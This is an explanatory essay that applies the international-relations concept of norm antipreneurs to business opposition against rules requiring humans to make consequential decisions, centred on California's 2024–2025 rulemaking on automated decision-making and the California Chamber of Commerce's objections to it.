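# Norm antipreneurs and industry resistance to limits on AI decision-making authority

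## What is a norm antipreneur, and which norm is at stake?

A norm antipreneur is an actor who defends an established order against people who want to replace it with a new standard of conduct. Alan Bloomfield, a scholar of international relations, introduced the concept to the study of how states resist new international norms. Researchers can also use it to study the companies, trade associations and governments that oppose the more recent proposal that humans, rather than AI systems, should control decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment.

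For example, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which regulates consumer privacy in the state, opened a rulemaking on 22 November 2024 with its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). Its proposals included letting people refuse to have automated technology make significant decisions about them. At work, this covered decisions on hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. The employment law firm Littler described the exceptions to this right as quite narrow.

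The rule's scope depended on how the agency defined "automated." Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) included any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. Under the October version, the *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), technology substantially facilitates a human decision when its output is a key factor in that decision. An employer whose managers relied heavily on a computed score would therefore fall under the rule even though the managers made the final choice.

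The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, objected to the California Privacy Protection Agency's proposed right to refuse automated decision-making technology. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a letter of 18 February, endorsed the aim of protecting privacy but denied that the agency had any power to create the right. The dispute is over one line of the privacy statute, quoted in a public comment released by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), that lets the agency write rules on "access and opt-out rights" with respect to a business's use of the technology. The line could support the proposed right, or it could cover only the opt-outs already in the statute, as CalChamber argued. Those opt-outs concern the sale of personal data, its sharing for targeted advertising and the use of sensitive information.

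CalChamber also argued that a decision is by definition not automated if a human can overturn it, and that software that only informs a person does not make a decision. It gave the example of a program that identifies missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. CalChamber wanted the opt-out to cover only significant decisions that software made without human involvement. In May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business association, similarly complained that the definition did not focus on high-risk tools operating without human oversight. The agency approved its regulations on 24 July 2025, and CalChamber (2025) predicted significant harm to the state's economy.

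### How a norm takes hold

The vocabulary for such disputes comes from the study of international politics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" separates norms from other rules, because breaking a norm brings disapproval as well as inconvenience. A norm need not be good, since slavery rested on the belief, shared by slaveholders and many others, that it was appropriate.

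Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications it prompts. The United States showed that it recognised an emerging norm against landmines when it explained at length why it had to keep them in South Korea, since it would otherwise have had no reason to explain.

A norm entrepreneur is an actor who tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Military commanders at the time regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that sparing the wounded and those who treated them was compatible with winning. Finnemore and Sikkink write that new norms always compete with older ideas of what is proper and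 with what people believe is in their interest.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. During *emergence*, norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm. Once a critical mass of states has adopted it, the norm reaches a tipping point and the *cascade* begins. Other states then join largely by imitation, because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy abroad or have leaders who care about their own standing. By the stage of *internalisation*, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most countries have with women's right to vote.

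Women's suffrage shows how uneven the pace can be. The norm took more than eighty years to emerge, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930, by which time twenty states had given women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had acted without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but later adopters often faced no such pressure.

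Finnemore and Sikkink infer from cases like this that norms rarely tip before about a third of all countries have adopted them. They add that some countries matter more than others, especially those without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. They present both points as tentative hypotheses and admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it. They also note that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. The one-third figure concerns countries, so it does not carry over to companies or to the fifty American states. The stages themselves apply more widely. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that many international norms began as domestic demands, and that legal scholars had found similar cascades within single countries.

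Written rules matter especially while a norm is emerging. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that most norms must be built into specific rules and organisations before they can reach the tipping point (suffrage was an exception), partly because rules settle what counts as a violation. A definition like California's therefore matters more than its technical appearance suggests, because whoever defines "automated" also decides which conduct would breach the norm.

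### The defenders of the status quo

Finnemore and Sikkink said little about people who resist new norms, and neither did most of the scholars who followed them. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argued that this had skewed the whole field. Researchers had mostly studied norms that spread, many of them liberal ones such as human rights and arms control. Campaigners had overcome the resistance in those cases, so a reader would conclude that resistance usually fails. Campaigns that changed nothing are harder to notice, but the absence of change is also an outcome. One exception Bloomfield found was Payne's study of the campaign for global labour standards. Opponents, mainly in developing countries, described the standards as a new form of protectionism, and the campaign largely failed.

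Bloomfield defines antipreneurs as actors who defend an entrenched normative status quo against challengers. The status quo can be entrenched in formal rules, such as treaties, court precedents and voting procedures, or in long practice, as wartime plunder was for centuries before 1815. Calling an actor an antipreneur describes its role without judging its cause. Japan and Norway defended the status quo on whaling until the 1982 moratorium and have been challengers since, though their opinion of whaling has not changed. Bloomfield adds that resisting a bad new norm may be the enlightened position.

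He places two intermediate roles between the committed entrepreneur and the implacable antipreneur. He draws his examples from the fight over financial regulation after the 2008 crash and the dispute over the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should act, by force if necessary, when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

- The **entrepreneur** wants change and agrees with fellow campaigners on what it should be. Occupy Wall Street played this part after 2008 when it attacked the financial industry's freedom to regulate itself.
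- The **competitor entrepreneur** also wants change but disputes the content of the new norm. After NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011, Brazil proposed a modified doctrine under the name "Responsibility while Protecting".
- The **creative resister** gives some ground while defending the essentials of the old order. Accounting firms and credit rating agencies did so after 2008 by promoting "moral" financial products with religious or environmental themes.
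- The **antipreneur** rejects the need for change. Global banks fought the proposed regulation outright, with alarming predictions, lobbying and campaign donations.

The financial examples and the role of creative resister come from Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn. Bloomfield claims the competitor entrepreneur as his own addition. In Campbell-Verduyn's account, the mix of outright and creative resistance largely worked, because the reforms adjusted market-based finance without replacing it.

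It is easier to assign an actor a role than to identify its motive. Bloomfield could not tell whether the creative resisters of 2008 had come to believe that some change was right or were retreating to win later. De Havenon, in a University of Chicago thesis that applies the roles to the responsibility to protect, found that competitor entrepreneurs such as India and South Africa tended to contest the doctrine by backing reforms, while only a few states voted against it. De Havenon concludes that states choose their method based on how openly they want to be seen opposing the norm. If that is right, a proposal to amend a norm is weak evidence that its sponsor supports the norm.

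Clifford Bob, who studied international battles over gun control and gay rights, saw only "rival entrepreneurs" who built coalitions, sought out friendly forums and smeared each other in much the same way. Bloomfield replies that neither issue had a heavily institutionalised international status quo to defend. Bob's model may therefore fit better than the antipreneur scheme where no status quo is entrenched, and it is debatable whether companies that resist rules on automated decisions are defending an entrenched one.

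Defenders of an entrenched status quo have what Bloomfield calls strategic and tactical advantages. The strategic advantages arise because a norm entrepreneur must prove both that the present order causes a moral problem and that the new norm would solve it, while an antipreneur needs to defeat only one of these claims. Calling the critics alarmist may be enough to defeat the first because, as the political scientist Jeffrey Legro found, people seldom abandon an arrangement that has not failed catastrophically. The second is vulnerable because a new norm has no track record, and its opponents can point to the money and effort already spent on existing arrangements and to the certain disruption of changing them. Legro observed that even a discredited orthodoxy tends to survive unless a credible rival with social support is ready to replace it.

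Particular institutions give antipreneurs tactical advantages, such as the power to stop precedents from accumulating. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann had argued that disputes over how to apply a norm usually strengthen it, since everyone learns what it requires. Bloomfield answers that a new norm needs precedents to grow, so each refusal to apply it damages it. In 2007 Western states wanted the UN Security Council to invoke the responsibility to protect over Darfur. China replied that governments still understood the concept differently and that the General Assembly should keep discussing it. The argument sounded like a request for clarity, but it withheld a precedent. The Council did not pass a resolution with similar language until 2009.

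Antipreneurs can also use veto points, stages in a decision at which one actor can block a proposal. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold the most obvious ones. A voting threshold can also block change. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its quotas, a rule that protected whaling until the 1982 ban and has protected the ban since. Delaying a proposal is easier still. Sudan rallied friendly governments to keep the UN Human Rights Council from discussing a critical report on Darfur, and a second group then wrote a report that left out the responsibility to protect. When Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked for a special adviser on the doctrine in 2007, opponents on the UN's budget committee delayed his request until 2010.

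Ban did get his adviser, and Bloomfield does not claim that defenders always win. He says their institutional advantages multiply whatever power they already have. A crisis can give either side an opportunity. The intervention in Libya at first seemed a victory for the responsibility to protect, but within a few years opponents were citing it as their best argument.

### Four ways to require a human

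The norm at stake in California is the human-authority norm, the principle that humans, not AI systems, should make or be able to overturn decisions with serious consequences. A human-decision requirement turns this norm into law by obliging someone to involve a person in a given kind of decision. Such requirements take four main forms, which differ in when the person becomes involved and who has to act first, as the example of a refused loan shows.

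Suppose Maria asks her bank for a $15,000 loan. Software scores her application at 610, below the bank's cut-off of 640, and the bank turns her down.

If the law states that *a human must decide*, the software may calculate Maria's score but may not refuse her the loan. A loan officer has to weigh her file, in which the score of 610 is one item among others, and may lend anyway. Maria gets this protection without doing anything. The bank pays for human judgement on every application, including the many that nobody would have contested.

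If *a human must review*, the software produces the refusal and an employee checks it before it takes effect, again without any request from Maria. This costs less because the reviewer starts from the software's decision. It also makes nominal review more likely, which is approval by a person who lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome. An employee who must check 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she cannot see Maria's payslips, or needs a manager's consent to depart from the score, the bank can comply with the rule without helping Maria.

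With *a right to appeal to a human*, the refusal takes effect at once. Maria has to learn that software was involved, know that she may appeal, and then do it. A person with authority to overturn the refusal then considers her case. People review only the contested cases, and the software's decision stands for applicants who never appeal. Under California's proposal, a business making significant decisions could offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, as the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin explained. The law firm Kelley Drye likewise told clients that a person with a right of appeal would have no right to opt out.

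*A right to opt out* applies before the bank decides. Maria can tell the bank not to use the software on her application, and the bank then has to decide by some other means. To use this right, she has to know about the software before it scores her and guess whether a loan officer would treat her better. Once the bank has refused her application, the right can't help her with it.

The first two forms put the burden on the bank and the last two put it on Maria, so a company might accept an appeal and still strongly oppose mandatory review. Narrow definitions can also reduce the number of decisions that any of the four covers. Suppose the software only recommends refusing Maria and a loan officer signs the letter. Maria could have opted out under a rule that used the agency's October definition, because the score was a key factor in the officer's decision. She could not have opted out under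 CalChamber's definition, which would not count the decision as automated because the officer could overrule the software. A clause that exempts a decision from a rule on automation if a human takes part is called a human-involvement exemption.

Such a clause has some merit, because it follows the ordinary meaning of "automated" and keeps a privacy rule from applying to every spreadsheet that an official consults. CalChamber also argued that the agency had conceded the point, since the appeal exception itself allowed a human to overturn the software's decision. But a right of appeal makes sense only if the software's refusal stands until somebody challenges it, and the fact that a person could have changed the result does not show that anyone considered doing so. Lawmakers can close part of the gap by defining a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement. The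 bank would then have to show what the loan officer actually did, and could not answer Maria's request to opt out just by pointing to the officer's signature.

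## Do companies that oppose these rules fit the definition?

An antipreneur defends the status quo, but a company that hands hiring or lending decisions to software is changing it, because people have traditionally made those decisions. Seen this way, the campaigner who wants to keep a person in charge is the one defending the status quo. Whether the label fits the company depends on which status quo the two sides are fighting over.

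The *legal status quo* is the set of rules in force, which mostly permit automation because few of them address it. The *customary status quo* is the practice of leaving serious decisions to people. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with scoring software, and a legislator then introduces a bill requiring a human to decide every application. If the bank opposes the bill, it defends the legal status quo after abandoning the customary one.

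The human-authority norm likewise looks new as law and old as custom, and each side gains by portraying the other as the innovator, who bears the burden of proof. Campaigners who ask for a new law take on the double burden that Bloomfield assigns to challengers. If they can present themselves as defenders of an old custom, the bank has to explain what was wrong with loan officers and why software would do better.

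Bloomfield clearly distinguishes entrepreneurs from antipreneurs only where the status quo is entrenched, and neither the legal nor the customary status quo here is as entrenched as a treaty. The legal one is largely a gap in the law that no legislature chose, though it is easy to defend because a bill to fill it can fail at any veto point. It also varies by place. European data-protection law already limits solely automated decisions, so a company that asks Europe to loosen those limits is challenging the legal status quo there. The customary status quo is weak in fields such as consumer lending, where banks have relied on computed scores for decades.

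Companies that oppose a new requirement that humans make certain decisions fit the definition of norm antipreneurs where the law now lets them automate those decisions, but not on the grounds that they are defending custom.

### How deployment can create a norm

The customary status quo can also shift from favouring one side to favouring the other. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that people who develop and use a technology can create norms without any public debate. They study weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They object that earlier scholars looked for new norms almost entirely in deliberation, where campaigners persuade and governments negotiate. Those scholars also concentrated on *fundamental norms*, which concern what is morally right, and neglected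 *procedural norms*, which concern what works within an organisation, such as speed or obedience to orders.

In their account, the process begins with the practical advantage of removing human supervision. A supervised weapon has to send information to a person and wait for a command. The delay makes the weapon vulnerable, and an enemy can interfere with the link. Once one armed force removes the person, others follow for fear of falling behind. The faster method becomes normal, and people may then come to see it as morally right too, for instance because it protects their own soldiers.

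Bode and Huelss's main evidence is the American drone programme. They argue that the routine use of drones for targeted killing made the further spread of drones harder to challenge, although the law remained unsettled. They also cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes, but the poll doesn't show that routine use caused this approval. Their argument about weapons that choose their own targets was mostly a forecast, since they acknowledged that fully autonomous systems were not yet operational. They also found procedural norms that discouraged such weapons. The American military had cancelled several costly programmes, according to one account because of a cultural reluctance to leave attack decisions to software.

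By this argument, a company may resist a rule by deploying AI before the rule is passed. Two years after Maria's bank dismisses its loan officers, a law requiring humans to make loan decisions would force it to recruit and train forty new ones, and applicants will be used to getting an answer within seconds. Because it acted before the legislature did, the bank can make the usual arguments of a status quo defender about sunk costs and disruption.

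Bloomfield's definition requires a challenger, so a bank that automates to save money is not an antipreneur if nobody has proposed a norm against it. Deployment gives a company something to defend, and the company becomes an antipreneur when it uses its existing use of AI to oppose a proposed rule, or when it rushes automation to forestall one. Outsiders will usually find it hard to tell a rushed deployment from an ordinary one.

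A more basic objection is that Bode and Huelss stretch the word "norm" to cover mere habit. Most offices send email, but nobody thinks it wrong to post a letter. If every efficient routine counts as a norm, a company makes norms whenever it buys software, and the concept explains little. International lawyers guard against this problem by requiring two things of customary law: consistent practice by states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or allows the practice. Bode and Huelss concede that drone use met neither condition.

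Organisations carry out their moral commitments through procedures, so a procedure often settles what a commitment means in practice. A bank may promise to treat applicants fairly, for example, but its lending manual determines what each applicant gets. Procedures can therefore have moral effects, though not every habit is a norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a better test, which is to look for conduct that people feel they have to justify. Suppose the bank keeps a few loan officers and lets them depart from the software's score. If an officer must write a memo whenever she lends to someone below the cut-off of 640, but never when she follows the score, then deferring to the software has become the standard. If she doesn't have to explain either choice, following the score is only a habit at the bank.

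By the same test, the old custom of human decision may also be a habit, since people may have decided loans for centuries only because no machine could. The American military offers better evidence of a norm, because commanders there had an alternative and hesitated to use it. CalChamber's emphasis on a human's power to overturn the software's decisions may also show that it expected its readers to care about human control, but that inference is weaker because the argument also served a legal purpose.

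### Who plays which part

Trade associations are the easiest to classify because they put their positions in writing. CalChamber acted as an antipreneur when it denied, in a letter, that California's privacy agency had any power to create a right to refuse automated decisions. In the same letter it acted as a creative resister, since it would have accepted an opt-out for significant decisions that software made alone. If De Havenon is right that actors choose their method partly for appearances, we can infer little from this concession about whether CalChamber's members accept the norm.

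An organisation that deploys AI can let others argue against limits on its use, so its own position has to be judged by its conduct. Bode and Huelss describe the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that South Korea has used in the Demilitarized Zone. In theory it can detect, select and fire on a person without human intervention, but they could not establish how easily its operators could switch it to that mode. A company could keep a similar option open. For example, a bank whose officers now approve every refusal might only need to change its settings to let the software refuse applicants alone. The bank has no clear role in Bloomfield's scheme until it makes that change or opposes a rule against it.

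Developers influence what their customers come to see as normal. Israel Aerospace Industries advertised it as a merit that its HAROP, a drone that destroys its target by crashing into it, could find, identify and attack targets without an operator. This comes close to promoting a rival norm, as a competitor entrepreneur does, though a sales description is weak evidence of a campaign. Some developers of general-purpose AI may instead be creative resisters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A developer that uses such claims to argue for voluntary standards accepts the need for standards but resists binding ones.

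Governments appear on both sides. California's agency promoted the norm when it proposed the opt-out. The U.S. Department of Defense is harder to classify. Its Directive 3000.09 of 2012 called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive and called it the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because it would expire after ten years. Mark Gubrud, a critic whose reading Bode and Huelss follow, replied that such expiry dates were routine and that officials could waive the restrictions. If Gubrud is right, the department was a creative resister that adopted the language of human judgement and kept its freedom to automate.

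### Limits on development and limits on authority

Companies have different interests in AI regulation, partly because the term covers two kinds of rule. The first limits AI *development* by restricting what a developer may build, train or release, for example by requiring safety tests before a model goes on sale. Only the second kind, which limits AI's *authority to decide*, puts the human-authority norm into law, by restricting what a bank, employer or hospital may do with a model after its release.

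A developer could consistently support a law requiring it to test its models and oppose one requiring a human to decide every loan. If it already tests its models, the testing law costs it little and may burden its rivals more. The loan law makes its product less valuable to banks. Maria's bank trains no models, but it would have to pay the loan officers. Banks can also disagree with each other, since one that kept its officers would benefit from a law that forced its competitors to rehire theirs. So neither a developer's call for binding AI regulation nor its opposition to limits on training is evidence of its position on human-decision requirements.

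Researchers also differ on how large technology companies treat regulation. *Regulatory moats* are rules that protect established firms by making it costly for others to compete. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology industry has seldom lobbied for new moats in recent decades, and large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. The two positions are compatible, because a firm that does well under existing rules has good reason to use its influence to keep them, as an antipreneur does.

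### Regulatory capture and ordinary lobbying

Birhane and colleagues' title refers to *regulatory capture*, an older and better-known concept, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that oversee it. In a discussion of AI, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and benefit most from it. The article also cites Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, under which capture includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, CalChamber would have captured California's agency if its letter had changed a single clause, and so would a privacy group that won a change in the other direction.

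Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition of capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry must have intended and caused the shift. Carpenter admitted in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define. He suggested looking for it in the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture occurs when special interests move policy away from a statute's purpose. He also treated capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

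In California, CalChamber and the agency disagreed about whether the privacy statute authorised a right to refuse automated decisions. If it did, a narrower rule would move policy away from the statute, and CalChamber's part in narrowing it might count towards capture. If it did not, the narrower rule would bring the agency back within the law. An observer has to settle this dispute before calling the result capture, but needs only to know that CalChamber defended the existing legal position against a proposed norm to call it an antipreneur.

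Evidence of capture is also hard to obtain. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about which outcomes could amount to capture in American AI policy and how companies might bring them about. Such interviews can identify plausible routes to capture but can't show how often companies succeed. Wei and colleagues also consider industry participation important to policymaking, so they don't treat influence alone as capture.

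Tran and colleagues tested one such route, information capture, in which well-resourced firms gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. But their study counted sources, and a company can also persuade a regulator in a private meeting or with an argument that cites none. They also repeat Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences does not prove capture.

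Supporters and opponents of a norm both lobby. A campaigner may lobby for human review, and a bank may lobby for a software tax credit without resisting any norm. The term "antipreneur" describes an actor's side in a dispute over a norm, whatever its methods, so it also covers lawsuits and deployments. It is especially useful where no regulation exists yet, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation, while an antipreneur can succeed by ensuring that a legislature never acts. The label does not establish that the antipreneur caused the inaction or that the public suffered from it.

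### Objections to fixed roles

Sorting actors into roles can make them look more consistent than they are. The International Chamber of Commerce fought binding obligations on foreign investors in the late 1940s, then drafted its own code for investors in 1949, so it resisted one norm and promoted another within a few years. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield arranged the roles along a spectrum and assumed, for the sake of theory, that events unrelated to the norm do not change an actor's identity. He added that empirical studies would have to allow for such change. An AI company may need a new classification within a year if its products or customers change.

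In *Dedicated to the Good?*, Carmen Wunderlich complains that scholars have used the term "norm entrepreneur" inconsistently and argues that advocacy can stabilise an existing order as well as challenge it. If so, a trade association that campaigns for the freedom to automate might be an entrepreneur for an old norm, and the term "antipreneur" would add little. But calling both sides entrepreneurs, as Clifford Bob does, would hide any inequality in their burdens of proof or their access to veto points.

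A deeper criticism comes from Pratt (2019), who argues in *From Norms to Normative Configurations* that scholars too often treat norms as fixed units that spread or die. For example, American officials who defended "enhanced interrogation" after 2001 denied that their methods were torture, rather than claiming that torture was acceptable. A scholar who says that these officials violated the norm has taken a side in that dispute. Pratt proposes studying how people apply and contest a standard in practice, though he accepts that the usual language of norms works well when a rule is distinct and obvious.

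The dispute over human authority has the same structure. CalChamber argued that a decision is not automated if a human can overturn it, not that machines should have the final word on who gets a job. Saying that CalChamber opposed the human-authority norm assumes that the norm requires more than a theoretical power to intervene. The risk that human review will be nominal is a good reason to assume this, but the assumption is still a judgement about what the norm means.

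Researchers can still use Bloomfield's roles despite these criticisms if they apply them to conduct rather than to whole companies. The claim that CalChamber is an antipreneur is too broad to test. A narrower claim would be that CalChamber defended the existing legal position in February 2025 against a proposed right to refuse automated decisions. Anyone can check that against the letter because it includes a date, a status quo and a proposal.

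## What do opponents of human-decision rules argue?

In its February 2025 letter, CalChamber argued for 32 pages, mostly about costs, definitions and the limits of the agency's power. Other opponents of AI regulation have argued that rival firms and countries will pull ahead, or that nobody can stop the technology. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

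### Efficiency

The efficiency argument is that software can make many routine decisions at least as well as people can, and does so faster and at lower cost. If that is true, requiring a person to take part in every decision raises prices and delays answers without improving the results. Suppose Maria's bank refuses 400 applications a day and a careful review of each takes fifteen minutes. The bank would need thirteen loan officers working eight-hour days to complete the 100 hours of review, and borrowers would probably pay part of the cost. A stronger version of the argument adds that human review makes decisions worse, for instance when a tired or prejudiced officer overrides a correct score.

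Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the cost argument on a panel in July 2025. *AI Regulation* (2025), a summary by the panel's co-host, George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, reports his warning that outlawing AI in ride-sharing apps would force companies to have a person dispatch each driver. The example was plausible, since California's draft rules, which CalChamber reproduced in an appendix, counted the allocation of work as a significant decision. In one example in the rules, a ride-sharing company that used software to allocate rides had to conduct a risk assessment.

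Crenshaw still thought it made sense to limit hiring decisions made by algorithms alone, because biased data or crude keyword matching could keep an applicant from getting a job. He wanted regulators to weigh the costs and benefits of each use instead of treating whole sectors as high-risk. Under that approach, a human-decision requirement could be justified wherever a mistake does serious harm.

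CalChamber focused on compliance costs. It complained that the agency's economic assessment understated what businesses would spend to build and maintain opt-out systems, and left out recurring annual costs.

### Innovation

Some opponents argue that rules requiring human decisions are hard to draft without discouraging innovation. A definition broad enough to prevent evasion will also cover ordinary software, and a business that cannot tell whether a rule covers its new tool may decide not to build it. Society then loses benefits that nobody can list in advance. These opponents therefore want regulators to write narrow rules aimed at known harms.

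CalChamber's best evidence was the agency's own list of exclusions. The draft exempted calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, but only if the business did not use them to make, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. CalChamber called this condition circular. The agency had tried to explain the distinction with two examples. The rule would not apply if a manager used a spreadsheet to add up the performance scores that colleagues gave to junior employees, but it would apply if the company used one to work out what its best managers have in common and promoted juniors who share those traits. The distinction makes sense, but it requires a company to examine how its staff use each program to know whether the rule applies.

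Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had helped draft the privacy statute, shared the concern. He told the board in November 2024 that the rules would in effect require risk assessments from almost any business using software. CalChamber also quoted a memo by its consultants, who estimated that stifling even a small fraction of adoption would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. That estimate assumes a policy discourages adoption and doesn't address how likely these rules were to do so.

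The same argument appears in disputes over AI development. In 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the effect of a California bill, SB 1047, on the state's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The bill would have imposed documentation and review duties on developers of the largest models, but it would not have required a human to make any decisions.

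### Competitiveness

Opponents also argue that human-decision rules put companies at a disadvantage against rivals the rules don't cover. In their view, a company bound by a costly rule charges more or responds more slowly, so customers and investors go elsewhere. The jurisdiction then loses business, and the people it wanted to protect end up dealing with unregulated companies. CalChamber asked the agency to apply the same standards as other privacy laws so that California businesses would not suffer "a regulatory disadvantage".

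The size of the disadvantage depends on whom the rule binds. If a rule applies based on where the customer lives, a bank in Nevada must give Maria the same choice as her bank in California. CalChamber itself objected that the agency's cost estimate left out businesses in other states that the privacy statute covers. Those businesses would also bear the cost, although a company with most of its customers in California would be affected more.

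Governments and AI developers argue that a country that regulates AI alone becomes less safe, because leadership in AI brings economic and military power, and regulation slows the country's companies while its rivals press ahead. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that it had to weigh concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". The AI Now Institute reports that President Trump later presented regulation as a way to lose the global race, and replaced his predecessor's executive order on AI with one revoking policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that many policymakers have embraced it since 2022. He thinks AI's security risks call for stronger regulation.

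The argument applies less directly to human-decision requirements. These do not slow model training, though they could leave developers with less money to invest.

### Authority, timing and consistency

A regulator can accept all of these points and still think its rule is worthwhile, but if the legal arguments succeed, the rule's merits no longer matter.

CalChamber first argued that much of the agency's draft regulations was invalid, even if they were useful, because the agency lacked the authority to issue them. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and California courts strike down regulations that enlarge the statute's scope. Voters created this agency in 2020 to protect consumer privacy, but by CalChamber's count the draft spent more than 45 pages on automated decisions, including rules on bias, explanations and the training of models.

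Opponents also argue that legislators should act first, because elected representatives should settle contested policy questions and an agency should not enact what they have declined to pass. CalChamber listed several bills that the Legislature had abandoned or the governor had vetoed, including AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for important automated decisions. CalChamber objected that the agency's five unelected board members were now adopting the same policies by regulation.

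CalChamber had itself opposed one of the failed bills, AB 1651, which would have restricted the software employers use to manage workers. In 2022 it labelled the bill a "job killer". Asking the Legislature to decide and then lobbying it to refuse is consistent, but the request moves the question to a place where opponents have more chances to block a rule, since a bill needs approval from committees, both chambers and the governor. China's proposal to keep discussing the responsibility to protect in the General Assembly gave opponents of that norm a similar advantage.

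Opponents who appeal to consistency argue that a state should adopt the rule others already have, because companies operate across borders and each different rule adds to their costs and confuses their customers. CalChamber cited the privacy laws of Colorado and Connecticut and the European Union's data-protection regulation in support of limiting the opt-out to decisions made without human involvement. It also noted that the 2020 ballot initiative called for compatibility with other privacy laws, though only "to the extent it advances consumer privacy and business compliance". Crenshaw added that differing state rules are hardest on small businesses, which may lack the capital to comply in every state. He suggested a national privacy standard or an exemption for small firms.

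Consistency has value, but this argument always counts against the first government to adopt a stronger rule. A new norm needs early adopters, and they cannot match a standard that does not yet exist elsewhere.

CalChamber also raised constitutional objections. It argued that some of the required disclosures and audits would violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to express opinions, and that federal trade-secret protection overrides state rules forcing companies to reveal how their software works. These claims concern notices, explanations and audits more than the right to refuse an automated decision. CalChamber's objection to vagueness does affect that right, because it is directed at the definition of the technology.

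### When is a decision automated?

CalChamber's most important argument for the human-authority norm concerns the meaning of a single word. It runs as follows:

1. The statute lets the agency make rules about automated decision-making technology.
2. According to the Cambridge Dictionary, machines carry out an automated process "without needing human control".
3. If a human can overturn a decision, the decision is not automated.
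4. The agency therefore has no power to regulate such decisions.

The third step does not follow from the second, because a process can run without *needing* human control even when a person is able to interfere. A lift is automatic although a passenger can press the emergency stop. If Maria's bank uses software to refuse her a loan and nobody looks at the result, the refusal did not need a human, even if the loan officer could have intervened.

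CalChamber also used more than one test. It would accept an opt-out for decisions made "without human involvement", which is stricter on businesses than a test of whether a human could intervene. It cited an even stricter test from Mactaggart, who had said that no opt-out was necessary if a human was "materially involved".

Whether the rule covers Maria's loan refusal depends on which test it uses. If a loan officer has the power to reverse the refusal but never sees it, the bank escapes the rule only under the test of whether a human can overturn the decision. If the officer signs the letter without reading her file, the bank can also claim human involvement. Only an officer who has weighed the file is materially involved.

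In its appendix, CalChamber proposed a definition limited to "solely automated technology" that a business uses for the "primary purpose" of making a significant decision. It also proposed changing the agency's example of an employer that uses software to assess job applicants' emotions, so that the result would be "dispositive" of whether an applicant advanced. The example would then no longer cover an employer whose recruiters treated the result as one consideration among several.

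### Inevitability in the Senate

Some opponents argue that limits on AI cannot work because the technology will spread regardless. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such ideas enter lawmaking, using six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She watched about fifteen hours of testimony, sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. She counted ten of sixteen participants as representing the technology industry, though elsewhere she gives the number of witnesses as 21.

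Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Dally told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can send the software around the world. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, doubted that a pause in development would ever happen and compared the industry to a gold rush.

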